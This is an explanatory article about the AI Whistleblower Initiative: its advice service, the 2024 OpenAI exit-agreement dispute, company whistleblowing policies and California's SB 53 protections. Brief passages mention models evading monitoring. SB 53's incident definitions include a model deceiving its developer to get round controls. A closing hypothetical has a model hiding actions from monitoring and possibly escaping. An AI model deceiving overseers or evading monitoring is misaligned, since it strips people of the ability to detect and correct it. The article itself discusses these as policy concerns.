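# The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the advice and legal protection open to AI lab insiders

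## What the AI Whistleblower Initiative is and why it was founded

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit project in Berlin that helps people inside the leading AI companies raise concerns about the companies' conduct. For instance, an employee worried about an unreleased model can turn to AIWI to find out whether the worry is well founded, find a lawyer, and learn how to report the concern with the least risk. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, lead the project, which was called OAISIS until 2025.

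A whistleblower is an insider, such as a current or former employee or a contractor, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The report may go to a manager, a regulator or a legislator. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a violation of law, so they suit an accountant who finds false entries in the books and can name the offence.

Whistleblower law suits AI researchers less well. Companies test their models before release, so the staff who run the tests may know of a dangerous ability that nobody outside the company knows about. There may also be no offence to report, because legislatures have written few rules about which AI systems a company may build. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that a law protecting reports of dangers to public health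 might cover some catastrophic risks, but that it is less clear whether it would cover the risks of AI persuasion.

### The dispute at OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024, having come to think that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI gave departing staff an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

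He disclosed this on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the agreements in Vox, and on 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the clause, except where it was mutual, and promised to remove it from its standard exit papers. Altman said he had not known about the equity provisions, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved them. The number of people who signed is uncertain, though a LessWrong post said it might be more than 500. AIWI knows of only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

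*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes OpenAI's retreat to press coverage and says that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Koch has an interest in that reading, since AIWI campaigns for new law, but the legal site Lawfare made much the same point when it wrote that OpenAI's promises left any other AI company free to propose similar contracts.

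On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six withheld their names, and four of those six were still at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies for four things:

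- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to create an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes the insiders' complaint that existing law focuses on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not ...". In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted.

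### Why people report and why they stay silent

Kokotajlo said he refused to sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at other industries to find out what motivates whistleblowers more generally. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each one, they typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields.

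Motives are the hardest of these fields to fill in because whistleblowers have good reason to claim noble ones. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case, looked at the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet, and marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was inconclusive. In the percentage ranges below, the low figure counts only the clear cases and the high figure also includes the unclear ones.

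| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 0 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Financial motive | 8 | 22 | 0 | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Social pressure against reporting | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |

The figure for moral motives needs some care because most of these people had other motives as well, and Beri and Baker could rule those out in only two cases. They also found no case in which a moral motive was clearly absent, so their criteria for one may have been loose. Money may be a stronger motive than it appears here, since only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

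Fear of retaliation was realistic. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases and unjustly dismissed the whistleblower in 20–30%, and 43–57% of the whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers. But everyone in the sample did report, with some success, so the figures on fear describe people who overcame it and don't show how many others stayed silent because of it. The sample is also skewed towards famous cases, which Beri and Baker think is largely why only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. This skew may also inflate the rate of retaliation, because a dismissal helps turn a complaint into a news story.

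AIWI's *Case Studies*, last updated in March 2026, cover the AI industry more directly. AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and have published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. According to the case studies, four of the six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first: Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft. For Kokotajlo and for Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, AIWI lists only external channels. However, *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, AIWI's announcement of the collection, describes all six as having tried internal channels first. In Beri and Baker's sample, the first report was internal in exactly half the cases, while at least 83% of the last reports were external.

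The six fared very differently afterwards. Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned, and Google later ended the project. Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but cannot find work. AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but its method made that result nearly certain. It counts public scrutiny as an effect, and it searched public sources, where a case that drew no scrutiny would be unlikely to appear. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

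The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all of them reached the public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI tracked 30 anonymous disclosures over the same months, of which these 16 dealt with AI safety. Anonymity is evidently much more common here than among Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, though the sources may not stay anonymous. One of the 16 cases is about OpenAI's search for leakers. Its security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff messages and email, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

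Neither collection can reach people who noticed something and kept quiet, but a survey that AIWI has designed with Coventry University might. AIWI asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten, and respondents need not name their employer. To keep outsiders from posing as lab staff, AIWI recruits through selected routes and includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", which seems to conflict with its promise, on the same page, to collect no metadata.

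The survey is still under way, and AIWI's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026, contains no report from it. The list mentions an earlier AIWI survey of lab employees, in which every respondent lacked confidence that government would understand or act on their concerns. AIWI's summary does not give the number of respondents, so the "100%" is weak evidence by itself. One insider's comment from AIWI's survey work is perhaps more informative. This person expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", which are harder to prove than a dismissal.

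### The organisation

Beri and Baker recommend that any government whistleblower office for AI consider including an advice body, because people who discover wrongdoing are often under great stress and violations of AI rules may be hard to recognise. AIWI does some of that work privately. It dates its own founding to early 2024, before Kokotajlo's refusal became public in May. If that date is right, the dispute at OpenAI cannot have been the reason for founding it, though the dispute is the best-known example of the problem. The Information, a technology news outlet, gives a later founding date, about a year before its report on the policy that OpenAI issued in January 2026.

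AIWI is hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association and one of the oldest groups of its kind, and is not a separate legal entity. The association's managing director, Kosmas Zittel, is on AIWI's team, which lists ten people, including three volunteers. Koch runs the project and Nebl looks after its technology and security. AIWI names no funders and gives no budget in its description of itself, although it asks companies for transparency.

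The founders' reasoning in AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* starts from the premise that the people likely to notice a risk first still lack legal protection for speaking up, and that most of them look for support far too late. AIWI therefore tries to reach them before they have told anyone. Its Third Opinion service puts an insider's anonymous question to independent experts, and it refers people who remain worried to lawyers and sources of legal funding. Koch and his colleagues also write policy analysis, mainly on California's AI law SB 53 and a proposed federal whistleblower act.

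### The campaign for public whistleblowing policies

Many insiders never reach a lawyer or a regulator because they report to their own company instead. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These percentages describe different groups, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk of retaliation, and an employer can hardly retaliate over a report it does not know about. Still, the figures explain why AIWI cares how companies handle internal reports.

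In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 signatories joined, including Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the open call, sets out two levels of transparency above the bare statement that a policy exists:

- **Level 1:** the company publishes the policy itself, so that outsiders can see whom it protects, where reports go, who investigates them and what appeal there is.
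- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2. The rating covers only openness, so a company with a poor policy can score well by publishing it. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their policies, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and it points to the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, which publish theirs. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

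In December 2025, Anthropic became the second company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Other misconduct fell under policies that were not public at the time. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise of continuing monitoring and of internal and external reviews, the first such commitment from a leading AI company. In July 2026, Anthropic described two more channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

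OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. A 13-page policy replaced it in January 2026. In the new policy, OpenAI (2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith and confirms that staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first. The policy does not list journalists among those authorities, and it treats leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) adds in its announcement that its confidentiality agreements still bar staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

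OpenAI's new policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes breaches of law and intentional breaches of OpenAI's own safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, barring special circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. A safety concern does not have to involve a breach. The compliance team reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information, and OpenAI sets no deadline for responding. An insider worried about a danger that breaks no law, as the signatories of the 2024 letter were, therefore gets the looser procedure.

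AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy and finds that the new one at least partly meets eight of them, although OpenAI said its revision was already in progress. The most serious remaining gap is that employees may not be able to enforce the policy. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a promise in an internal policy may not bind it in court. The policy also contains no right of appeal, a common omission in the industry. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, all eight companies scored zero on appeals and on measuring whether their whistleblowing systems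 work.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies in late January 2026. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it has a policy but keeps it private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

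## How the initiative advises an insider, and how its work was received

An insider first has to decide whether there is anything to report. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, faced that decision in late 2022 while testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. OpenAI gave the outside testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and they found its safeguards trivially easy to break. Labenz could not tell how much this mattered, so he described it to friends in the AI safety community. One of them suggested going to OpenAI's board. He did, and OpenAI dropped him from the project, saying he had talked to outsiders.

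Labenz tells this story in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch from August 2025. Labenz has given AIWI money and helped it raise more, so he is not a neutral host. He also reports that in AIWI's survey of lab employees, about half of the respondents doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The number of respondents is missing, as it is for the survey's other results. Koch adds that a senior safety employee at one company rated doubt about whether a concern is serious as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. He warns that his sample is small.

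### Third Opinion

AIWI addresses this doubt with Third Opinion, a free service for asking experts questions anonymously. AIWI built it with one of the 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers, after talking to 170 governance researchers and some insiders. It announced the launch on 12 December 2024 in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024).

The guide to AIWI's *Third Opinion* service uses an invented employee called Tom as its example. His company, Omega AI Labs, does not publish the results of its evals, which are tests of what a model can do. Tom suspects that this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he may be overreacting, and he does not want outsiders to learn of the practice.

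Tom begins by writing a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't point to him or his employer: "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI suggests that he imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and ask whether that colleague could work out who sent it.

Tom submits the form from his own computer over Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by passing traffic through several relays. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and nonprofits use to receive anonymous material, and AIWI hosts its copy on an encrypted server in Germany. Tom gets a code for logging back in. He has to check for a reply every day or two because AIWI stores no email address and cannot notify him.

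AIWI's staff then offer him a call through anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real names. They need to know only what type of organisation he works for, so that they can find independent experts, and that he is honestly looking for help. Together they replace his question with three others:

- What should decide whether a lab publishes its evals?
- In which circumstances should it publish them, and in which should it not?
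- What have the leading labs done in public so far?

To answer the old question, an expert would need to know things about Omega that Tom cannot reveal. The new questions are better because their answers are criteria that Tom can apply himself to facts only he has. AIWI recommends the same approach for other subjects. For example, someone in Kokotajlo's position could ask what kind of non-disparagement agreement would be unusual or possibly illegal, especially when vested equity depends on it.

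Tom suggests two researchers whose work he knows, and AIWI adds a third. AIWI recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel. They must have no meaningful tie to the insider's company, and they see the question only after accepting confidentiality terms. Tom learns their names only if he asks and they agree, but he can refuse to send his question to anyone who stays anonymous. The experts may use what they learn in their own research if they conceal its source. AIWI tells them never to advise anyone to break a contract.

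The answers take about three weeks. AIWI passes them to Tom and sends his follow-up questions back to the experts, and he uses the guidance to persuade his team to change its policy. If he had still been worried, AIWI would have offered to connect him with a whistleblower organisation. AIWI deletes all conversation data after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the user asks. Because experts may also take 21 days to reply and AIWI does not define inactivity, an insider who doesn't log in while waiting could conceivably lose the exchange. AIWI advises logging in every three to five days during the wait.

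Tom's problem suits the service unusually well. Every lab has to decide whether to publish its evals, so asking about it reveals nothing about him or his lab. A strange ability in one unreleased model would be much harder to ask about. AIWI wants questions to be as specific as possible, because vague ones get generic answers or none, but if only six people know about the ability, a specific question may make the insider easy to identify. An expert may also wrongly reassure an insider who has left out an important detail to stay anonymous. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

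### From a concern to a report

AIWI advises insiders who remain worried to find out how the law protects them before they do anything else. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, its November 2025 guide to funding, puts this most plainly: "Get pro bono legal advice first to understand your situation and rights." Pro bono legal advice is free. The rest of AIWI's guidance is spread across several guides and interviews, but it forms a sequence.

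Rights come first because they depend on what a person reports, to whom, and in which country. Koch told Labenz that EU law protects internal reports quite strongly. It also lets people go public if a regulator fails to respond in time, or at once if they have reason to fear collusion. In the United States, he said, protection is a patchwork, and there is almost none for going public. An insider who goes to a journalist before checking the law may lose their protection.

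AIWI next advises insiders to find a lawyer who specialises in whistleblowing, and to do so early. Koch says a person can easily become a whistleblower without noticing. For example, an employee raises a worry that the manager does not share, then takes it one level up. The employee sees this as ordinary business, but the manager may resent it and write a bad performance review. A lawyer consulted beforehand can say which steps are safe. Lawyers can also deal with an agency on the client's behalf and protect the client's anonymity in a way that, according to AIWI, the agency's staff cannot guarantee.

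AIWI advises insiders to share no specifics with anyone until they have a lawyer. Legal privilege keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court proceedings, but it does not cover talks with a nonprofit. In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, AIWI asks people who want a referral to leave out every detail of their concern, because the conversation is "not legally privileged" and could come out in a later case. Third Opinion carries the same risk, since a court could force AIWI to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted. Once the insider has a lawyer, AIWI can introduce the experts it found earlier, where the law permits, and they can then discuss the details under privilege.

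Many people confide in a friend or colleague before they think of a lawyer, so AIWI runs a free 60-minute online course for people close to lab employees. The course covers how to listen without giving bad advice, what records an insider should keep, and which mistakes have undermined whistleblowers.

All of these contacts should take place on private devices, from the first message, because an employer can inspect its own computers, email and networks. For Third Opinion, AIWI also suggests a public network that the insider does not regularly use, and Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace on the computer. It recommends that insiders disguise their writing style by rewriting the question with a language model that runs on their own machine. A commercial chatbot would be a poor substitute because the insider's employer might operate it.

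The insider chooses a channel only after that. Koch distinguishes reports inside the company, reports to a regulator, and disclosure to the public. Labenz suggested that these are steps to take in order, and Koch replied that insiders tend to see it that way but that the law may allow something different. His main worry about regulators is their competence. He imagines an interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of models, trying to explain to a state attorney general a problem that the researcher does not fully understand. AIWI pushed for a dedicated AI channel at the EU AI Office, which oversees the largest models in Europe, and that channel now exists.

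The sequence protects the insider well, but it may not always serve the public. A lawyer's duty is to the client, and for many clients the safest course will be to say nothing. AIWI accepts this and stresses that none of the organisations it recommends will press anyone to disclose.

### The claim that existing law already helps

AIWI tells insiders that they "may already have more legal protection" than they think, even if no law covers their particular AI risk. It says that one of the most common misconceptions it meets is that insiders have no protection without such a law. It argues that the risk may still involve a breach of an older law, and that whistleblower statutes protect people who report such breaches. In California the main statute is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of any violation of law.

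AIWI's advice is weakest on identifying which law a company has broken. It suggests that a company which knew how people were misusing its models, and failed to take reasonable precautions, might be liable under SB 53, California's computer crime law, or two federal statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Wire Act. The computer crime laws are aimed mainly at people who break into systems. The Wire Act is a 1961 law against betting by wire, and AIWI does not explain how it applies to AI companies.

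AIWI's examples from the SEC's whistleblower programme are more persuasive. The programme offers protection against retaliation and can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money that the government recovers. AIWI lists three kinds of problem at AI companies that might qualify:

- agreements that restrict what staff may disclose;
- safety concerns that would interest federal agencies, including those that deal with national security;
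- failure to disclose major risks, including large gaps between a company's public statements and what happens inside it.

Koch explained to Labenz how the last of these could turn a safety problem into a securities case. Suppose a company tells investors to buy its shares because it is the safest in the industry, and cites its published safety policy as proof. If it then ignores the policy, it may have misled investors, which could be securities fraud. The insider would be reporting the false statement, so no law would need to require the safety measure. Koch presents this as a creative use of the law. The approach would fail if the company had made no such promise, or had kept it and still built something dangerous.

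The restrictive agreements have already been challenged under a federal rule that forbids anyone to impede people from contacting the SEC about possible securities violations. According to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that campaigns for the federal bill, OpenAI's whistleblowers alleged in a 2024 complaint that the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

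The SEC has since "de-emphasized" enforcement of the rule, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies. The briefing also warns that the time limit for bringing fraud cases will outlast the present administration, so a report made now might still lead to a case later. Insiders who report only within their company are not covered by the anti-retaliation law behind the SEC's reward programme, which since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling has protected only people who have reported to the SEC.

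AIWI's claim is therefore true of only some concerns, and an insider without legal training would have trouble telling which. That is a good reason to see a lawyer, and AIWI makes the claim on a page meant to persuade people to do so.

### Lawyers and money

AIWI's directory profiles organisations that have mostly worked with whistleblowers outside AI. Three of them do much of their work in technology:

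- **Psst** is for people who have seen only part of a problem. They can leave an encrypted report in its digital "Safe", and Psst looks for similar reports so that several people can come forward together. According to AIWI, its founders include Jennifer Gibson, formerly legal director of The Signals Network, and Amber Scorah, a writer who helps people tell their stories.
- **The Signals Network** has supported whistleblowers from Twitter and Uber, and is strong in dealing with the media. It took about 40 cases in a year, a third of them in technology.
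- **Whistleblower Aid** represented Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. It charges nothing except a small share of any SEC reward.

AIWI also lists WHISPeR for national security cases, the Government Accountability Project, Protect in Britain, and its own host in Germany. The selection is not independent, since AIWI thanks the heads of some of these groups for their help and several of them signed its campaign for published policies. But the groups have experience that AIWI lacks, and AIWI offers to fill gaps in their technical knowledge. It has also given some people at risk specially secured devices.

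A clear case may cost an insider little, because some lawyers work for a share of what the government recovers. If the employer retaliates, AIWI puts the usual legal fees at $20,000 to $200,000 and the average loss of income at 7–10% a year. It lists three funds that can help. All three offer free advice under legal privilege, and an insider can stay anonymous in the first consultation.

| Fund | Legal matters covered | Outside lawyers' fees | Living, security and health costs | When it pays |
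|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | AI safety, US only | Yes | No | Usually after the costs arise |
| Psst | Technology and AI, worldwide | Limited | Yes | Can pay in advance |
| The Signals Network | Several industries, worldwide | Yes | Yes, but not long-term living costs | Prefers to pay in advance |

None of the funds publishes the size of its grants. Each decides case by case and may refuse, and none will support someone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the LASST fund does not ask whistleblowers to prove financial need, though it does consider need when a relative or journalist applies. An application to the Signals Network fund takes one to two days and must come through a lawyer, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. That fund may consider the applicant's assets. AIWI recommends approaching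 one fund at a time unless the matter is urgent, so that fewer people know about the case.

Sources disagree on whether the LASST fund is still open. AIWI presents it as active, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it "Inactive". The fund's status matters because LASST, which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, is the only one of the three that specialises in AI safety.

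### Reception on LessWrong and the EA Forum

In summer 2025, AIWI posted its campaign for published whistleblowing policies on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The posts got little response, even though many people who work on AI safety read both sites. On LessWrong, *Call on AI Companies* drew comments from two outsiders. One supported the cause and asked how AIWI planned to force companies to act. The other, a researcher who works on evals, offered to help.

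AIWI replied to the first that the companies already claimed to have internal channels and that US law already forbade retaliation against people who report violations of law. But it said an employee who reported only a breach of the company's own safety policy would have no protection unless the company had turned that policy into rights the employee could enforce in court. This was two months before California enacted SB 53. AIWI added that even where protection exists, reports may go to the managers involved, or to a personnel department that does not know how to handle them. It planned to win companies over by showing them the business benefits, then through demands from their own staff, and finally through public pressure. It also hinted at further measures that "we won't share yet".

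Nobody challenged the post's most serious allegation, that several companies' policies probably violate the EU's whistleblowing directive. AIWI offered the details only by private message. By November 2026, the only comment under *Call on AI Companies* on the EA Forum was from ChandiniStensel, who works on research and communications at AIWI and pointed readers to the organisation's new case studies.

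Neither discussion covered whether insiders should trust Third Opinion. LessWrong readers had raised that question about a different service in 2024, when a researcher who monitors AI companies offered to connect potential whistleblowers with people who could help. One reader asked for strong evidence that he was unusually trustworthy with confidential conversations. He answered that he could not really provide any, but that people should be able to get good advice without trusting him.

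AIWI's staff never need to learn a user's name or employer, but users still have to trust them to run the server as described and to notice when a question reveals too much. Koch points out that anyone can read the published security tests of the GlobaLeaks software, but those tests cannot show how carefully AIWI runs its copy. AIWI warns that complete security is impossible and that much depends on the user's precautions.

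Usage figures would be the best evidence, but AIWI has published none for Third Opinion. The missing figures include how many questions the service has received, how many it has answered, and how many users went on to see a lawyer. Judging by the secured devices, some people at risk appear to have turned to AIWI, though not necessarily through Third Opinion. AIWI cannot describe individual cases because they are confidential, but a yearly total would reveal little about anyone, and AIWI asks AI companies to publish similar figures about their own channels.

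## California's SB 53: who is protected, and for reporting what

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) long predates the state's AI safety law and forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of law. The employee can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees are protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the information showed a breach. The protection applies whether or not reporting the problem was part of their job.

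The section has two serious limits for staff at AI companies. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of the law. It also lets an employer act against someone who discloses trade secrets, and a company could argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, extends California's whistleblower protections in two ways. It gives AI companies new safety duties, so Section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach of them. It also protects a smaller group, called covered employees, when they report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

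### Reporting a breach of SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. It puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which also have high revenue. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
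- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

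Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but they don't have to publish a framework.

In summer 2025 AIWI complained that an employee who reported only a breach of the company's own safety policy had no protection. SB 53 has largely closed that gap at large frontier developers by making it illegal for a company to violate its published safety framework. Each company still writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to breach, which leaves employees little to report. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

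### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such a person can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

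- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and huge cyberattacks that a human directs with a model's help.

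A critical safety incident is mostly something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes harm;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

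SB 53 requires a company to report theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, but the law's whistleblower section also counts theft that causes property damage. This affects who is a covered employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, notes that the wider wording could cover anyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, "covered employee" might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety qualify, but a court may have to decide.

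The two protections differ in other ways that an insider should know about before choosing where to report.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's own protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
| What they can report | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety duties |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
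| Inside recipients | A manager, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A manager, or another covered employee who can do so |
| Trade secrets | The employer may punish disclosure | The text has no exception |

Neither protection expressly covers disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient of employees' reports, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. LawAI adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress.

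SB 53 also doesn't say, as Section 1102.5 does, that it protects reports employees make as part of their job. A company might argue that this omission leaves a safety researcher's reports unprotected. That argument looks weak, because SB 53 defines covered employees by their safety duties and protects what they tell their managers.

### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

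An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, and that would be easier if few employees were covered.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because the employer usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also grant temporary relief before the case ends, and can order the company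 to pay a winning employee's lawyers' fees.

SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a report to the attorney general, but the ban would not free a former employee to criticise the company in the press.

An employer that retaliates can owe a penalty under Section 1102.5 of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. SB 53 sets no penalty of its own for retaliation, and Section 1102.5 ties the $10,000 to breaches of that section, so it may not apply where an employee reported only a danger that broke no law. A large frontier developer that makes a false safety statement or fails to report an incident can owe the state up to $1 million per violation. LawAI thinks $10,000 will not deter companies of this size, though a lawsuit for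 damages might.

### Three invented insiders

Suppose that Ruth, Victor and Dana all work in California on the same unreleased model at a large frontier developer.

Ruth is a safety researcher. She sees the model hide some of its actions from the company's monitoring software, and she fears that a later version could escape the company's control. The company has broken no law, so Section 1102.5 does not help her. SB 53 probably protects her, because assessing such risks is her job, but the harm she reports must be large enough. Reporting only that the model hides its actions would probably not be enough. She would do better to explain how an escaped model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, for instance by attacking a power grid. She can take that report to the attorney general without telling her manager first.

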